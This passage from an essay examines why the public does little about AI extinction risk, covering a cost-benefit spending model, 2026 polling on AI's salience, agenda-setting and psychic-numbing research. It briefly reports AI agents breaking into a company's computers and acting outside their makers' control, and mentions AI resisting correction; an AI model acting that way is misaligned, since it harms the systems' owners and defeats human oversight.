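where s is the share of income that goes on safety, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, and v is the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption. Average consumption is about $56,000, so a life worth $10 million comes to about 180 years of it. With a risk of 1 per cent and a low guess of 0.01 for η, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 per cent.

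For his full calculation, Jones assumes a 1 per cent risk that arrives after ten years. He assumes that money could remove up to half of this risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy in the model is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year, which reduces the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. He then changes one assumption at a time.

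| Assumption | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future people count too, as many as are alive now | 29.5% |

Nobody knows the true values, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from ranges he thought plausible. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1 per cent and was at least 1 per cent in 65.1 per cent of the runs. In 33.1 per cent of them, the best policy was to spend nothing, because the risk was low or money did little to reduce it.

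These results look too high by Jones's own figures. Spending 15.8 per cent of $85,000 a year for ten years costs each person about $134,000. It removes a third of a percentage point of risk, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model seems to compare one year's cost with a benefit that takes ten years of spending to achieve. Counting the cost of all ten years has the same effect in the formula as dividing the risk by ten. A 1 per cent risk would then justify no spending, since Jones finds that the best share is zero when the risk is 0.1 per cent. A 5 per cent risk would justify spending 8.3 per cent of GDP, the share he gives for a 0.5 per cent risk.

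So the benchmark depends on how large one thinks the risk is. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question, and anyone who accepts that range can still justify a very large budget. The result also depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk, and Jones had no data on that. His extinction risk also includes people using AI to make a virus, so only part of the spending would go to alignment.

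Actual spending is far below even the low end of his range. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) puts 1 per cent of American GDP at about $290 billion a year and claims that spending falls short by a factor of more than a thousand. Ord's older figure for worldwide spending was in the tens of millions. Anyone who thinks the risk is 5 per cent could conclude that Americans care far less about dying from AI than about dying at work.

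This conclusion would be a mistake, because Jones's model treats the whole population as one decision-maker. In his baseline, the country as a whole removes a third of the danger. If one American pays her share of the bill and nobody else changes what they do, she removes about a billionth of the danger (a third divided by 340 million). If the risk is 1 per cent and her life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth a hundredth of a cent to her. A worker who refuses a dangerous job, by contrast, avoids all of the extra risk. So the same woman could insist on extra pay for dangerous work, vote for a national safety budget and never give a dollar to an AI campaign, without contradicting herself.

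### Why inaction doesn't reveal indifference

Under the rule, a person acts when p × V × d + b > c. An observer sees only whether she acts, which depends on all five terms. If p × V × d is close to zero, any of the three factors could be the reason.

Suppose Hannah and Ivan both hear about a meeting on AI risk. Each thinks a catastrophe has a 30 per cent chance of happening. Each values an evening at $50 and would get $20 worth of pleasure from the company. Hannah cares a great deal, and would value averting the catastrophe at $1 billion, a hundred times the value she places on her own life. Ivan doesn't care at all. The table shows what each of them does if they believe that attending would remove a billionth of the danger, or a millionth.

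| Person | V | d | p × V × d + b | c | Attends? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hannah | $1 billion | 1 in a billion | $20.30 | $50 | No |
| Ivan | $0 | 1 in a billion | $20 | $50 | No |
| Hannah | $1 billion | 1 in a million | $320 | $50 | Yes |
| Ivan | $0 | 1 in a million | $20 | $50 | No |

When attending seems almost useless, Hannah's concern adds only 30 cents to the value she places on going, so she stays at home, as Ivan does. An observer couldn't tell from their absence which of them was more concerned.

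Hannah's absence does prove that p × V × d is less than $30, the cost of her evening minus the pleasure of the company. Given her beliefs, V must then be below $100 billion, or 10,000 times the value of her own life. So, like almost everyone, she doesn't value every stranger's life as highly as her own.

Inaction is also weak evidence that someone doesn't care. Suppose half the public cares about extinction from AI, one in a hundred of those people would go to a march, and nobody else would. Learning that a person didn't march would then raise the probability that she doesn't care from 50 per cent to 50.25 per cent.

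A defender of the claim of apathy could reply that people act on other things despite a tiny d. They vote, and none of the million people who marched in New York in 1982 could have expected to disarm a superpower alone. These examples are a good reason to doubt that a low d explains everything, but they don't show that those who stay at home are indifferent. A march that half the neighbourhood is joining offers company and a sense of duty done, which both count towards b in the rule. A gathering of 150 strangers offers much less of either. The difference in turnout could therefore come from b, with V the same.

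The defender could also say that anyone who really cared would at least find out what works, since an hour's reading takes less time than an evening out. This reply is more persuasive when applied to the people who told Quinnipiac they were very concerned. But people who are sure that nothing will stop the companies don't expect to find anything useful, so the reading isn't worthwhile for them.

### What would tell them apart

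In the table, Hannah and Ivan behave differently once they believe that the act works, so to test for concern, an observer should look at acts that take little effort or money and that people know to be effective. If 80 per cent of those who care would perform such an act and nobody else would, then a person who didn't perform it would have an 83 per cent chance of not caring, instead of 50.25 per cent.

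Signing a petition takes little effort, but few people can say what one more signature achieves. After an Anthropic researcher's warning about extinction made the news, someone started a Resistbot petition asking the US Senate to ban superintelligence. The petition, *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!*, had 645 signatures by mid-September 2026. Most people who didn't sign had probably never seen it, and others may not have cared or may have thought it pointless.

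Emails to British lawmakers come closer to a proper test, because someone has estimated their effect. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* estimates that more than 10,000 emails from the group's British subscribers won the support of about 5 to 10 parliamentarians, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. If the estimate is right, this is a large effect for a few minutes' work. But these parliamentarians only signed a campaign statement, and nobody knows how much a signed statement reduces the danger. If Hannah values the time an email takes at $2 and gets no pleasure from sending it, she should still send it as long as each new supporter removes more than about a hundred-thousandth of the danger. She can't find out whether that is true. Most people have never seen the estimate, and what they do depends on the effect they believe an email has.

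An experiment could control that belief. Researchers could give each participant $10 to keep or donate to a campaign, and tell a randomly chosen half what earlier donations had achieved. On average, the two groups would care equally and get the same satisfaction from looking generous. If the informed group gave more, at least some participants must have cared enough for the effect of their money to matter. If both groups gave almost nothing, indifference would become more likely, but so would disbelief, since learning how to reduce the danger wouldn't matter to someone who thinks it is science fiction. The researchers would therefore need to ask about p beforehand, which would still mean relying on stated beliefs.

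A referendum on a safety tax would be another test of concern. One vote almost never decides the result, but when it does, it determines whether everyone pays, including the voter. She can therefore compare her own tax bill with the protection that the whole country's money would buy, because the tiny chance of casting the deciding vote reduces the expected value of both equally. Voting against a small tax that she believes would remove a third of a danger she considers likely would be much better evidence of indifference than staying away from a march.

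## Salience: how often the danger comes to mind, and what it competes with

Hannah and Ivan had heard about a meeting on AI risk and had to decide whether to go. Most people who tell a pollster that AI could endanger humanity probably never reach such a decision, because they stop thinking about the danger when the call ends. The danger has little salience for them, meaning that it seldom comes to mind unprompted and, when it does, other things matter more.

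People can be concerned about something that isn't salient to them. Suppose Julia rates her concern about AI at 6 out of 10, her mother's health at 8 and her rent at 9. A frightening news story raises AI to 7, but it still ranks third, and she still spends her evenings thinking about the rent. A month later, a company proposes to build a data centre at the end of her street. AI now comes up whenever she talks to a neighbour, so it has become more salient, although she doesn't think it is any more dangerous than before.

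The political scientist Christopher Wlezien argued in *On the Salience of Political Issues* (2005) that an issue can be important to people without being a problem. A voter may care more about the economy than about anything else, but she won't call it the country's biggest problem during a boom. Similarly, someone who thinks AI matters enormously but trusts engineers to make it safe wouldn't call it a problem.

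### Three ways of asking

Gallup regularly asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?", without offering a list of answers. In July 2026, it interviewed 1,200 adults by telephone, and fewer than 0.5 per cent, or at most about six people, gave an answer that Gallup classed as "advancement of computers/technology", the category closest to AI (Gallup, 2026). The share was 1 per cent in both August and September, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, a running table of the results. In September, 30 per cent named the government or poor leadership, 13 per cent the cost of living and 10 per cent immigration.

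The wording explains some of this. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone in 2040 could reasonably answer "inflation", because Gallup asked about this country today. Gallup may also have classed answers about AI taking people's jobs as unemployment. But only 1 per cent named unemployment in September, so adding all of them would bring the total for AI to about 2 per cent at most.

People don't seem to mention AI much even when they can give several answers. In December 2025, AP-NORC's *2026* (2025) asked 1,146 adults to list up to five problems, facing the United States or the world, that they wanted the government to work on. AI was not among the ten most common answers, the tenth of which was taxes, at 13 per cent. Before the 2026 midterm elections, Pew asked voters what they most wanted to hear candidates for Congress talk about. According to Kauno diena's *JAV kadencijos vidurio rinkimai*,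 a Lithuanian report, 29 per cent named economic problems and 9 per cent named the runner-up, ethics in government, so AI can't have got more than 9 per cent.

The figures are much higher when pollsters name AI themselves. Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters how important each of 16 issues was to their vote in the midterms, and 44 per cent called AI very important, which put it 11th. Hartig (2026), in *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*, reports that the survey covered 3,917 voters from 28 September to 4 October. The highest figure comes from a poll of voters that CNN reported in November 2026, in which 23 per cent called AI and data centres crucial to their vote and another 33 per cent called them a major factor.

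The share of Americans for whom AI is a leading issue could be 1, 44 or 56 per cent, depending on the survey question. Other issues show the same gap between open-ended questions and questions with a list of answers.

| Issue | Most important problem (Gallup, adults, September 2026) | Very important to vote (Pew, registered voters, autumn 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| The economy | 31% (all economic problems) | 84% |
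| Healthcare | 3% | 68% |
| Education | 1% | 62% |
| Immigration | 10% | 59% |
| Violent crime | 1% | 52% |
| Abortion | 1% | 46% |
| Gun policy | under 0.5% | 45% |
| AI | 1% (computers or technology) | 44% |
| Environment and climate | 1% | 41% |

People answering an open question search their memory and stop after one or two answers. Gallup's percentages for September add up to 133, or about 1.3 answers per person. People given a list see issues they had forgotten, and can call as many issues very important as they like. Pew's 16 percentages add up to 823, so the average voter called about eight of the issues very important. AI's 44 per cent is a little below the list's average of 51 per cent.

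An issue's rank also depends on what else is on the list. In a poll by Blue Rose Research, AI came 29th of 39 issues but ahead of guns and abortion, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*. In Pew's list, AI was a point or two behind both. In a September poll by Emerson, AI regulation came just after immigration and petrol prices, according to UA.News' *War with Iran ranks among key US midterm issues*. Campaigners and their opponents could therefore choose between these polls to argue that voters care a great deal about AI or hardly at all.

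In CNN's figures, AI and data centres were at least a major factor for 56 per cent of voters, but larger shares named other issues. In the exit poll that CBS News (2026) reported on election night, roughly nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. When voters had to choose one issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

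### What voters mean by AI

Neither Pew's question nor CNN's measures the fear of losing control of AI separately from other concerns. Pew listed "artificial intelligence" without specifying a concern, and CNN's item combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose for reasons unrelated to alignment. In a separate Pew question, 61 per cent of voters disliked political leaders who supported building data centres near them, and 8 per cent liked them. A man who votes against a data centre because he expects higher electricity bills could truthfully say that AI and data centres were crucial to his vote.

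Jobs are another reason to care about AI. In the Blue Rose poll, nearly four in five people were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from losing their jobs to AI. The pollsters explained AI's growing importance as an issue without mentioning extinction.

Voters who considered loss of control crucial should have called AI and data centres crucial, so their share is at most roughly CNN's 23 per cent. It may be far lower. Pollsters could find out by asking everyone who calls AI crucial to explain why in their own words.

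### Whether salience rose in 2026

Salience may have risen sharply in 2026, when AI agents broke into a company's computers and AI developers themselves called for a slowdown. Over the same period, stated worry about humanity's future stayed level in the Reuters/Ipsos polls. If salience did rise, people were thinking more often about a danger they had already acknowledged.

Answers to Gallup's open question show little sign of this. The share naming computers or technology was 1 per cent in December 2025, according to an earlier release (Gallup, 2026). It was below 0.5 per cent from January to March, 1 per cent in April, below 0.5 per cent from May to July, and 1 per cent in August and September. Because Gallup rounds its figures, one extra respondent can move the result from below 0.5 to 1 per cent. Interviewing for the September poll began on 1 September, so it may have missed some of the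 news that followed. On this evidence, the summer's events did not make AI one of the first things Americans think of when asked about the country's problems.

Prompted questions suggest that salience rose. Gizmodo reports that AI gained more in importance over the year than any other issue in Blue Rose's list, though it still ranked 29th. In April, only 6 per cent of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues, compared with 93 per cent for inflation and the cost of living (Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026)). By November, CBS News was treating data centres as an issue that had emerged during the campaign. These sources don't establish a clear trend, because the staff were guessing about voters, and CNN and Pew each provide only one data point.

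Some worries did rise. Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27 per cent of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up from 20 per cent a year before. People who worry more about their jobs have a reason to think more about AI, which would explain both increases even if their fear of extinction had not changed.

AI most likely moved up the middle of voters' lists of concerns because of jobs and data centres, but stayed well below prices, healthcare and the war with Iran. These polls don't show whether people thought more often about losing control of AI.

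### How the news decides what comes to mind

Most people know of AI systems escaping their makers' control only from the news. In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw studied how the news affects which issues voters consider important. During the 1968 presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues the government should concentrate on, and measured how much attention newspapers, magazines and television gave to each issue. The two rankings almost matched, with a correlation of 0.97. McCombs and Shaw concluded that the media influence which issues people think about, whatever their effect on people's opinions.

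The correlation alone can't show this, because editors may cover what their readers already care about. Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder addressed that objection with an experiment in 1982. They invited people to watch the evening news for a week and secretly added stories to some of the broadcasts, for example about weaknesses in America's defences. People who saw the defence stories came to regard defence as a more important national problem, while those who saw the ordinary news did not.

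Harold Zucker argued in 1978 that the news has more influence on issues people don't experience directly. A shopper notices inflation every time she buys groceries, even if newspapers ignore it. Nothing in her routine reminds her that an AI system might one day resist correction, so she will probably stop thinking about this danger when the coverage stops. A data centre or a redundancy notice keeps her thinking about AI for much longer, but about a different problem.

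Agenda-setting also helps to explain why so much news about AI barely affected Gallup's figures. It depends on an issue's share of the coverage, and in 2026 AI was competing with a war that was also raising the price of petrol. Americans who followed the companies' calls for a slowdown may well have followed the war more closely.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed in *Availability* (1973) that people judge how common or likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. In one of their studies, most participants thought that more English words start with K than have K as their third letter. They were wrong because it is easier to think of words by their first letter. In the rule for when a person acts, news about AI can therefore make someone ask whether to act and also raise p, the probability she assigns to the catastrophe, by making it come to mind more easily.

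Nobody has lived through a human extinction, so people who try to imagine one caused by AI have to draw on other memories, perhaps of *The Terminator* or of a chatbot that couldn't count the letters in a word. The attack by OpenAI's agents gave them a real example of AI acting outside its makers' control. But it killed nobody, so it may be easier to recall as a story about hacking. This would fit the ABC poll, in which far more people were worried about hacking than about extinction.

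### Why attention fades

News coverage rarely stays on one problem. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in which public interest rises and falls. Experts worry about a problem before the public notices it. A dramatic event then alarms people, who are at first confident that society can solve the problem if it tries. Gradually they learn how much a solution would require, including from them. They get discouraged, bored or frightened of thinking about it, and another problem takes its place.

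Terrorism is an extreme example of fading concern. In the month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, 46 per cent of Americans told Gallup that it was the country's top problem. By August 2026 fewer than 1 per cent did, according to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans' top concern* (2026). Interest in gun policy fell much faster. Gallup (2022) found that the share of voters who called it extremely important fell from 55 per cent shortly after the May 2022 school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, to 38 per cent four months later. The share of AP-NORC's respondents who cited abortion fell from 16 per cent in December 2024 to 4 per cent in December 2025.

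Downs thought the cycle was most likely when a problem has three features: it harms only a minority of people, it results from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and it isn't exciting enough to hold an audience. Losing control of AI has the first two so far. Hardly anyone has suffered from it, and the development that creates the danger also provides useful products and large profits. The third is less clear, because AI companies keep producing new systems and incidents for reporters to write about, and machines escaping human control make an exciting story. People could see and smell pollution, unlike misalignment, and this was partly why Downs expected interest in the environment to fade more slowly than interest in most problems.

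Even brief public attention can lead to new policy. In June 2022, while voters still considered gun policy as important as the economy, Congress passed a law on gun violence. Downs also observed that agencies and programmes set up at the height of public interest usually survive its decline. If he is right, a short period of high salience may do more to make AI safe than years of moderate concern, provided that someone has a bill ready.

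### The people who keep following an issue

A minority stays interested in a problem after most people have moved on. Philip Converse, who doubted that many Americans had real opinions about policy, accepted that some people follow one or two subjects closely, and called these groups "issue publics". Jon Krosnick found in *Government Policy and Citizen Passion* (1990) that only a small share of citizens care passionately about any given issue, and that different issues engage different people. Those who consider an issue very important to them personally have more stable opinions about it and give it more weight when choosing a candidate.

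Because of issue publics, a figure of 1 per cent in Gallup's poll is less discouraging for campaigners than it looks. The environment also got 1 per cent in September, yet it has had a large and successful movement for decades. When Gallup instead gave voters a list of 11 issues in October, 29 per cent called climate change extremely important to their vote, though this was the lowest figure for any issue listed (UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*). A movement can recruit from the 1 per cent who think of its issue first and rely on the votes of many more who agree when reminded.

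One per cent of American adults is about 2.7 million people, about 90 times as many as ControlAI counted writing to lawmakers in the United States and Britain together. So even if salience is the largest obstacle for the public as a whole, it can't be the only one. Many of the 2.7 million may be worried about jobs or social media and have no interest in superintelligence. But if even a tenth of them were thinking about loss of control, most of the people who consider it the country's main problem have never sent a letter through ControlAI.

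### Whether one worry drives out another

If people can only worry about so much at once, rising prices could make them worry less about AI. The psychologist Elke Weber called this limit a "finite pool of worry" in a 2006 article on why global warming did not yet frighten people. She cited a study of farmers in Argentina, in which those who became more worried about the climate became less worried about political risks, although those risks had not changed.

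The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers test the idea that people have a finite pool of worry, because it gave billions of people something new to worry about. Darrick Evensen and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 people in the UK about climate change in April 2019 and again in June 2020. If the pool were finite, they should have become less worried about climate change. Their concern hardly fell, and they considered climate change a bigger threat than the virus.

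In a 2023 article, Matthew Sisco and colleagues, including Weber, used surveys and Twitter posts to study worry and attention separately. They found that people paid less attention to climate change as they paid more to COVID-19. But people who worried more about the virus did not worry less about the climate, and if anything worried more. This makes sense, since someone can fear two things at once but has limited time to talk about them. It would also explain how the public could think about AI less often, because of the war or the cost of living, while being as worried about it as before.

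Both studies concern climate change, which people had been hearing about for 30 years. A less familiar worry may be easier to displace, but nobody has run the same test on AI during a crisis. Gallup's data can't show whether this is true of AI, because its question leaves little room to name more than one or two problems. In every month from March to September 2026, the answers added up to between 133 and 137 per cent. When more people named one problem, fewer named others, even if they were still just as worried about them.

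### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics of extinction warnings fear that AI's dangers compete for attention, so that people who are thinking about the end of humanity will stop noticing biased decisions and false information. In 2023, an editorial in *Nature*, which Price quotes, told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price asks why people shouldn't care about both.

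Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms in *Existential Risk Narratives About Artificial Intelligence Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2025. They ran three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and the UK. Some participants read headlines that portrayed AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read headlines about present dangers, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The researchers then compared how worried the groups were about future catastrophes and about present harms. If talk of extinction is a distraction, people who read the headlines about catastrophe should have been less worried about present harms than the others.

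Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without reducing their concern about present harms, including biased decisions and job losses. All groups were much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe. Gilardi concluded that public discussion should not be a choice between the two kinds of risk, according to *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the University of Zurich's summary of the research.

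The large samples and random assignment make this good evidence about how people react to a few headlines. It matches the COVID-19 studies, in which a new worry didn't displace an old one. It also has the same limitation, since participants could say they were worried about both dangers and never had to choose between them. Reading one headline about extinction takes little attention, but a year of them might take much more, because each fills space that an editor could have given to a story about a biased hiring system.

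Governments and funders also have limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against the idea that individuals are distracted, but considers the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

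*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk (2025)* finds little support for such an effect. Attention to AI's immediate problems did not fall as people began to discuss extinction, and in some cases it grew. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would give, since attention to those problems might have grown even more without the talk of extinction. But it suggests that interest in AI as a whole was growing, in which case both dangers could get more attention at the expense of subjects unrelated to AI.

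## Psychic numbing: why feeling does not grow with the number of lives at stake

Psychic numbing is the weakening of feeling as the number of lives at stake grows. A person can follow every story about AI and agree that it might kill everybody, yet feel less about it than she felt about one missing child. Of the explanations for inaction, this comes closest to apathy in the strict sense, because it concerns V, how much preventing the catastrophe matters to her. It would be an odd kind of apathy, though, since she might still go to a lot of trouble to help a single stranger.

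### From Hiroshima to the psychology of large numbers

In 1962, the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed survivors of the atomic bomb in Hiroshima. Many told him that soon after the explosion, with dead and dying people around them, they had stopped feeling anything, although they knew what was happening. In *Death in Life* (1967), he called this psychic numbing. It was useful right after the bombing, because rescue workers who felt everything could not have gone on working. Lifton later used the term for people who had lived with nuclear weapons for decades and felt nothing in particular about them.

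The philosopher Günther Anders had already made a similar argument about people who had never been near a bomb. In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (1956; roughly, "the obsolescence of humankind"), he wrote that people's power to make things had outgrown their power to imagine and feel the effects. One aircrew can kill a hundred thousand people, which is more than anyone can mourn. Anders called this mismatch the "Promethean gap". He thought that some events are too large to feel, just as some sounds are too faint to hear, and he wanted people to train their imaginations to close the gap.

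Lifton's survivors felt too much and shut the feeling off, whereas the people Anders described never had the feeling. Most people who read that AI could kill 8 billion are presumably more like the people Anders described. Someone who gets frightened and pushes the thought away is closer to Lifton's survivors, but that is avoidance, which is a different explanation for apathy.

In *If I look at the mass I will never act*, the psychologist Paul Slovic (2007) asked why the world had stood by during genocides such as Rwanda's in 1994, when 800,000 people were murdered in about 100 days. The title comes from Mother Teresa, who said she would act if she looked at one person instead. Slovic argued that people help when they feel something, and that they feel something when they pay attention to an image, especially a face, which a death toll doesn't give them. He quotes the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi,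 who would have risked his life for one suffering man but said of nuclear war, "I am unable to multiply one man's suffering by a hundred million."

### How value could rise with the number of lives

Slovic drew several curves to show how the value of saving lives might depend on how many are saved. The first is a straight line, because every life adds the same value. He thinks most people would accept this if they reasoned about it. Another curve gets steeper, because very large losses threaten the survival of a whole community as well as its members. Slovic considers both curves defensible, and the steeper one seems especially suited to human extinction.

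He thinks that people's feelings follow neither. In the 19th century, Ernst Weber and Gustav Fechner found that people notice changes in proportion to what is already there. Someone holding a letter notices the weight of an added coin, but someone holding a suitcase does not. S. S. Stevens later described many such sensations with the formula

ψ = Φ^β

where Φ is the strength of the stimulus, ψ is how strong it seems, and β is usually less than 1. If β is 0.5, as in some studies of brightness, a light four times as intense looks only twice as bright. When Slovic applies this to human lives, the curve rises steeply at first and then flattens. Saving 88 people hardly feels different from saving 87.

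A flattening curve never falls, so it can't explain why people would do less for a million victims than for one. Slovic therefore proposed a final curve, on which feeling is strongest for one person, weakens when there are two, and eventually collapses. He gave no formula for it, so the table uses 1 divided by the fourth root of the number of lives, chosen only for illustration. For the flattening curve, the table uses a β of 0.5. Saving one life counts as 1 in every column.

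| Lives saved | Straight line | Flattening | Collapsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 0.32 |
| 1 million | 1 million | 1,000 | 0.03 |
| 8 billion | 8 billion | 89,000 | 0.003 |

These differences matter a great deal in the rule for when a person acts. If a woman values each of 8 billion lives at $10 million, joining a campaign that removes a billionth of a 5 per cent danger to all of them is worth $4 million to her. On the flattening curve, everyone's survival is worth only 89,000 times as much as one life, so joining is worth about $45, which might still be enough for her to give up an evening. On the collapsing curve, joining is worth far less than a cent.

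The answer also depends on whether she divides the total before reacting to it. A billionth of a danger to 8 billion people amounts to eight lives. If she thinks of her contribution as a 5 per cent chance of saving eight people, she is on the steep part of the curve, and joining is again worth more than a million dollars to her, although the facts are the same.

There is some experimental evidence that this kind of repackaging works. *Insensitivity to the value of human life* (Fetherstonhaugh et al., 1997) describes earlier experiments in which people judged a war with nine times as many deaths as another to be only about three times as great, as a β of 0.5 would predict. But the paper reports that when the experimenters gave the same casualties as deaths per day instead of deaths per war, people's judgments rose almost exactly in proportion to the numbers.

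### Birds, refugees and research grants

Scope insensitivity means valuing a benefit almost the same whatever its size. In the best-known example, from 1993, the economist William Desvousges and colleagues asked Americans how much their households would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. Some read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, others 20,000 and others 200,000. The three groups offered an average of $80, $78 and $88, respectively.

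One explanation, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues later proposed, is that people who read the question picture a single bird soaked in oil. How bad that picture makes them feel determines how much they offer, so the number of birds has almost no influence.

There are reasons to be cautious about this survey. The oil company Exxon, which was facing claims for the damage from the *Exxon Valdez* spill, paid for the research and had an interest in showing that such surveys were unreliable. The questionnaire also told people that even 200,000 birds were only about 2 per cent of the population, so all three losses may have seemed small. When the economist Richard Carson reviewed similar surveys in 1997, he found that most respondents offered more money when more was at stake, though seldom in proportion.

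Limited budgets may also partly explain why the amounts people offer to pay rise so little with the number at stake. A reader of the forum post *Scope insensitivity* objected that someone willing to spend $100 on saving 10 swans can't spend $1 million on saving 100,000, however much she thinks they are worth. This is a fair objection to any study that asks people what they would pay themselves, but it is less of a problem when they judge how somebody else should spend money.

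Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked people to judge a programme that would bring clean water to Rwandan refugees and save 4,500 lives. People considered it more beneficial if the refugees were in a camp of 11,000 than if they were in a camp of 250,000. The number of lives saved was the same, but it was 41 per cent of the smaller camp and less than 2 per cent of the larger one.

In another of their studies, people were asked how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 for a disease that threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 for one that threatened 290,000. If a life is worth the same in both cases, the required number should not differ. But people were willing to pay about $1,100 per life for the rarer disease and only $100 for the more common one.

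In both studies, people seem to have reacted at least partly to the proportion saved. Slovic and colleagues found the same with airport safety equipment. Students who read that the equipment would save 98 per cent of 150 people supported it more than students who read that it would save 150 people. It is hard to judge whether saving 150 people is a lot, but saving 98 per cent is obviously good.

A catastrophe that could kill everyone puts 100 per cent of the group at risk, so if people respond to proportions, they should feel more strongly about extinction than about a disaster that kills a million people in a large country. The same tendency would discourage them from acting, though, because one person's effort might remove only a billionth of the danger. The studies of refugee camps and medical grants may therefore help explain why one citizen's contribution to preventing extinction feels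 like nothing, but they don't show that people will be numb to extinction itself.

### One named child against millions

The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to give more to a particular person than to people described by statistics. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) reports four experiments on the effect at a university in Pennsylvania. The researchers paid people $5 to fill in an unrelated questionnaire, then handed them a letter from the charity Save the Children and an envelope for any donation.

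In the third experiment, which had 159 participants, some saw a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who was at risk of starving, and gave an average of $2.38. Others read that food shortages were affecting more than 3 million children in Malawi, along with similar figures for other countries, and gave an average of $1.14. A third group got both Rokia's story and the statistics and gave an average of $1.43, so adding the statistics to her story reduced donations.

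The researchers also tried to correct the inconsistency by telling half of the participants in their first experiment that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. Gifts to Rokia fell from $2.83 to $1.36, but gifts to the statistical victims hardly changed ($1.17 without the lesson and $1.26 with it). The lesson made people more consistent only by making them less generous to Rokia. If this holds for AI, telling the public about psychic numbing would not make people care more.

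In *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) considered four possible causes of people's stronger response to an identified child than to a statistic, including how vivid the victim is and how certain the harm is. Their experiments again pointed to the proportion of people at risk who can be saved. A girl trapped in a well is the only person in danger, so rescuing her saves everyone at risk.

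Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov tried to find out how few victims it takes to weaken people's response. They asked Israelis to help pay for treatment that would save either one sick child or a group of eight. The sum needed was the same in both cases, but people gave more to the one child. In a later Swedish study, which Slovic also describes, students gave less to even two children together than to either child alone. This is the main evidence for his collapsing curve.

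But when Kogut and Ritov also asked people to choose between helping one of the eight children and helping the other seven, 69 per cent chose the seven. People know that more lives matter more when they compare the two options, but they forget it, or fail to feel it, when they see only one. Warnings about AI usually present one disaster, with no smaller one for comparison.

### What later studies found

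The evidence for a special response to one victim has become much weaker since Slovic wrote. In 2016, Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments on the identifiable victim effect and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and the help people offered. Identification therefore explained about a quarter of 1 per cent of the variation in helping. The effect seemed to depend on conditions such as a photograph of a single poor child.

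Even that may be too high. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalysed the same results and found signs that journals had been more likely to publish positive findings. After they allowed for this, the correlation was practically zero. They also repeated two of Small and colleagues' experiments with a larger sample, and participants were no more generous to Rokia than to the statistical victims. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only attempt to repeat the original work and classes it as a failed replication.

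Maier and colleagues asked people to imagine donating, whereas Small and colleagues let participants give away real dollars. An imaginary gift costs nothing, which may have hidden a difference. The same caution applies to the results other researchers got when they repeated one of Kogut and Ritov's studies with 1,835 Americans. Participants offered about as much for eight sick children as for one, but they could pledge at most $5 of imaginary money, and many pledged the maximum.

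Marcus Butts and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion in a 2019 review of research on compassion fade, the decline in helping as the number of victims grows. They found that this decline does tend to occur. They also found that people facing many victims expected their help to have less impact (d, the difference an act makes) and expected to feel less good about giving it (b, the reward of taking part). A smaller gift to a larger group is therefore weak evidence that the donor cares less about the group.

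In *Numbing or sensitization?*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) repeated two of the studies by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues with 4,799 people. Both attempts to replicate one study succeeded, but all three attempts at the other found the opposite of the original result, with people preferring to save a smaller proportion of a larger population. The procedure seems to affect even the direction of the bias.

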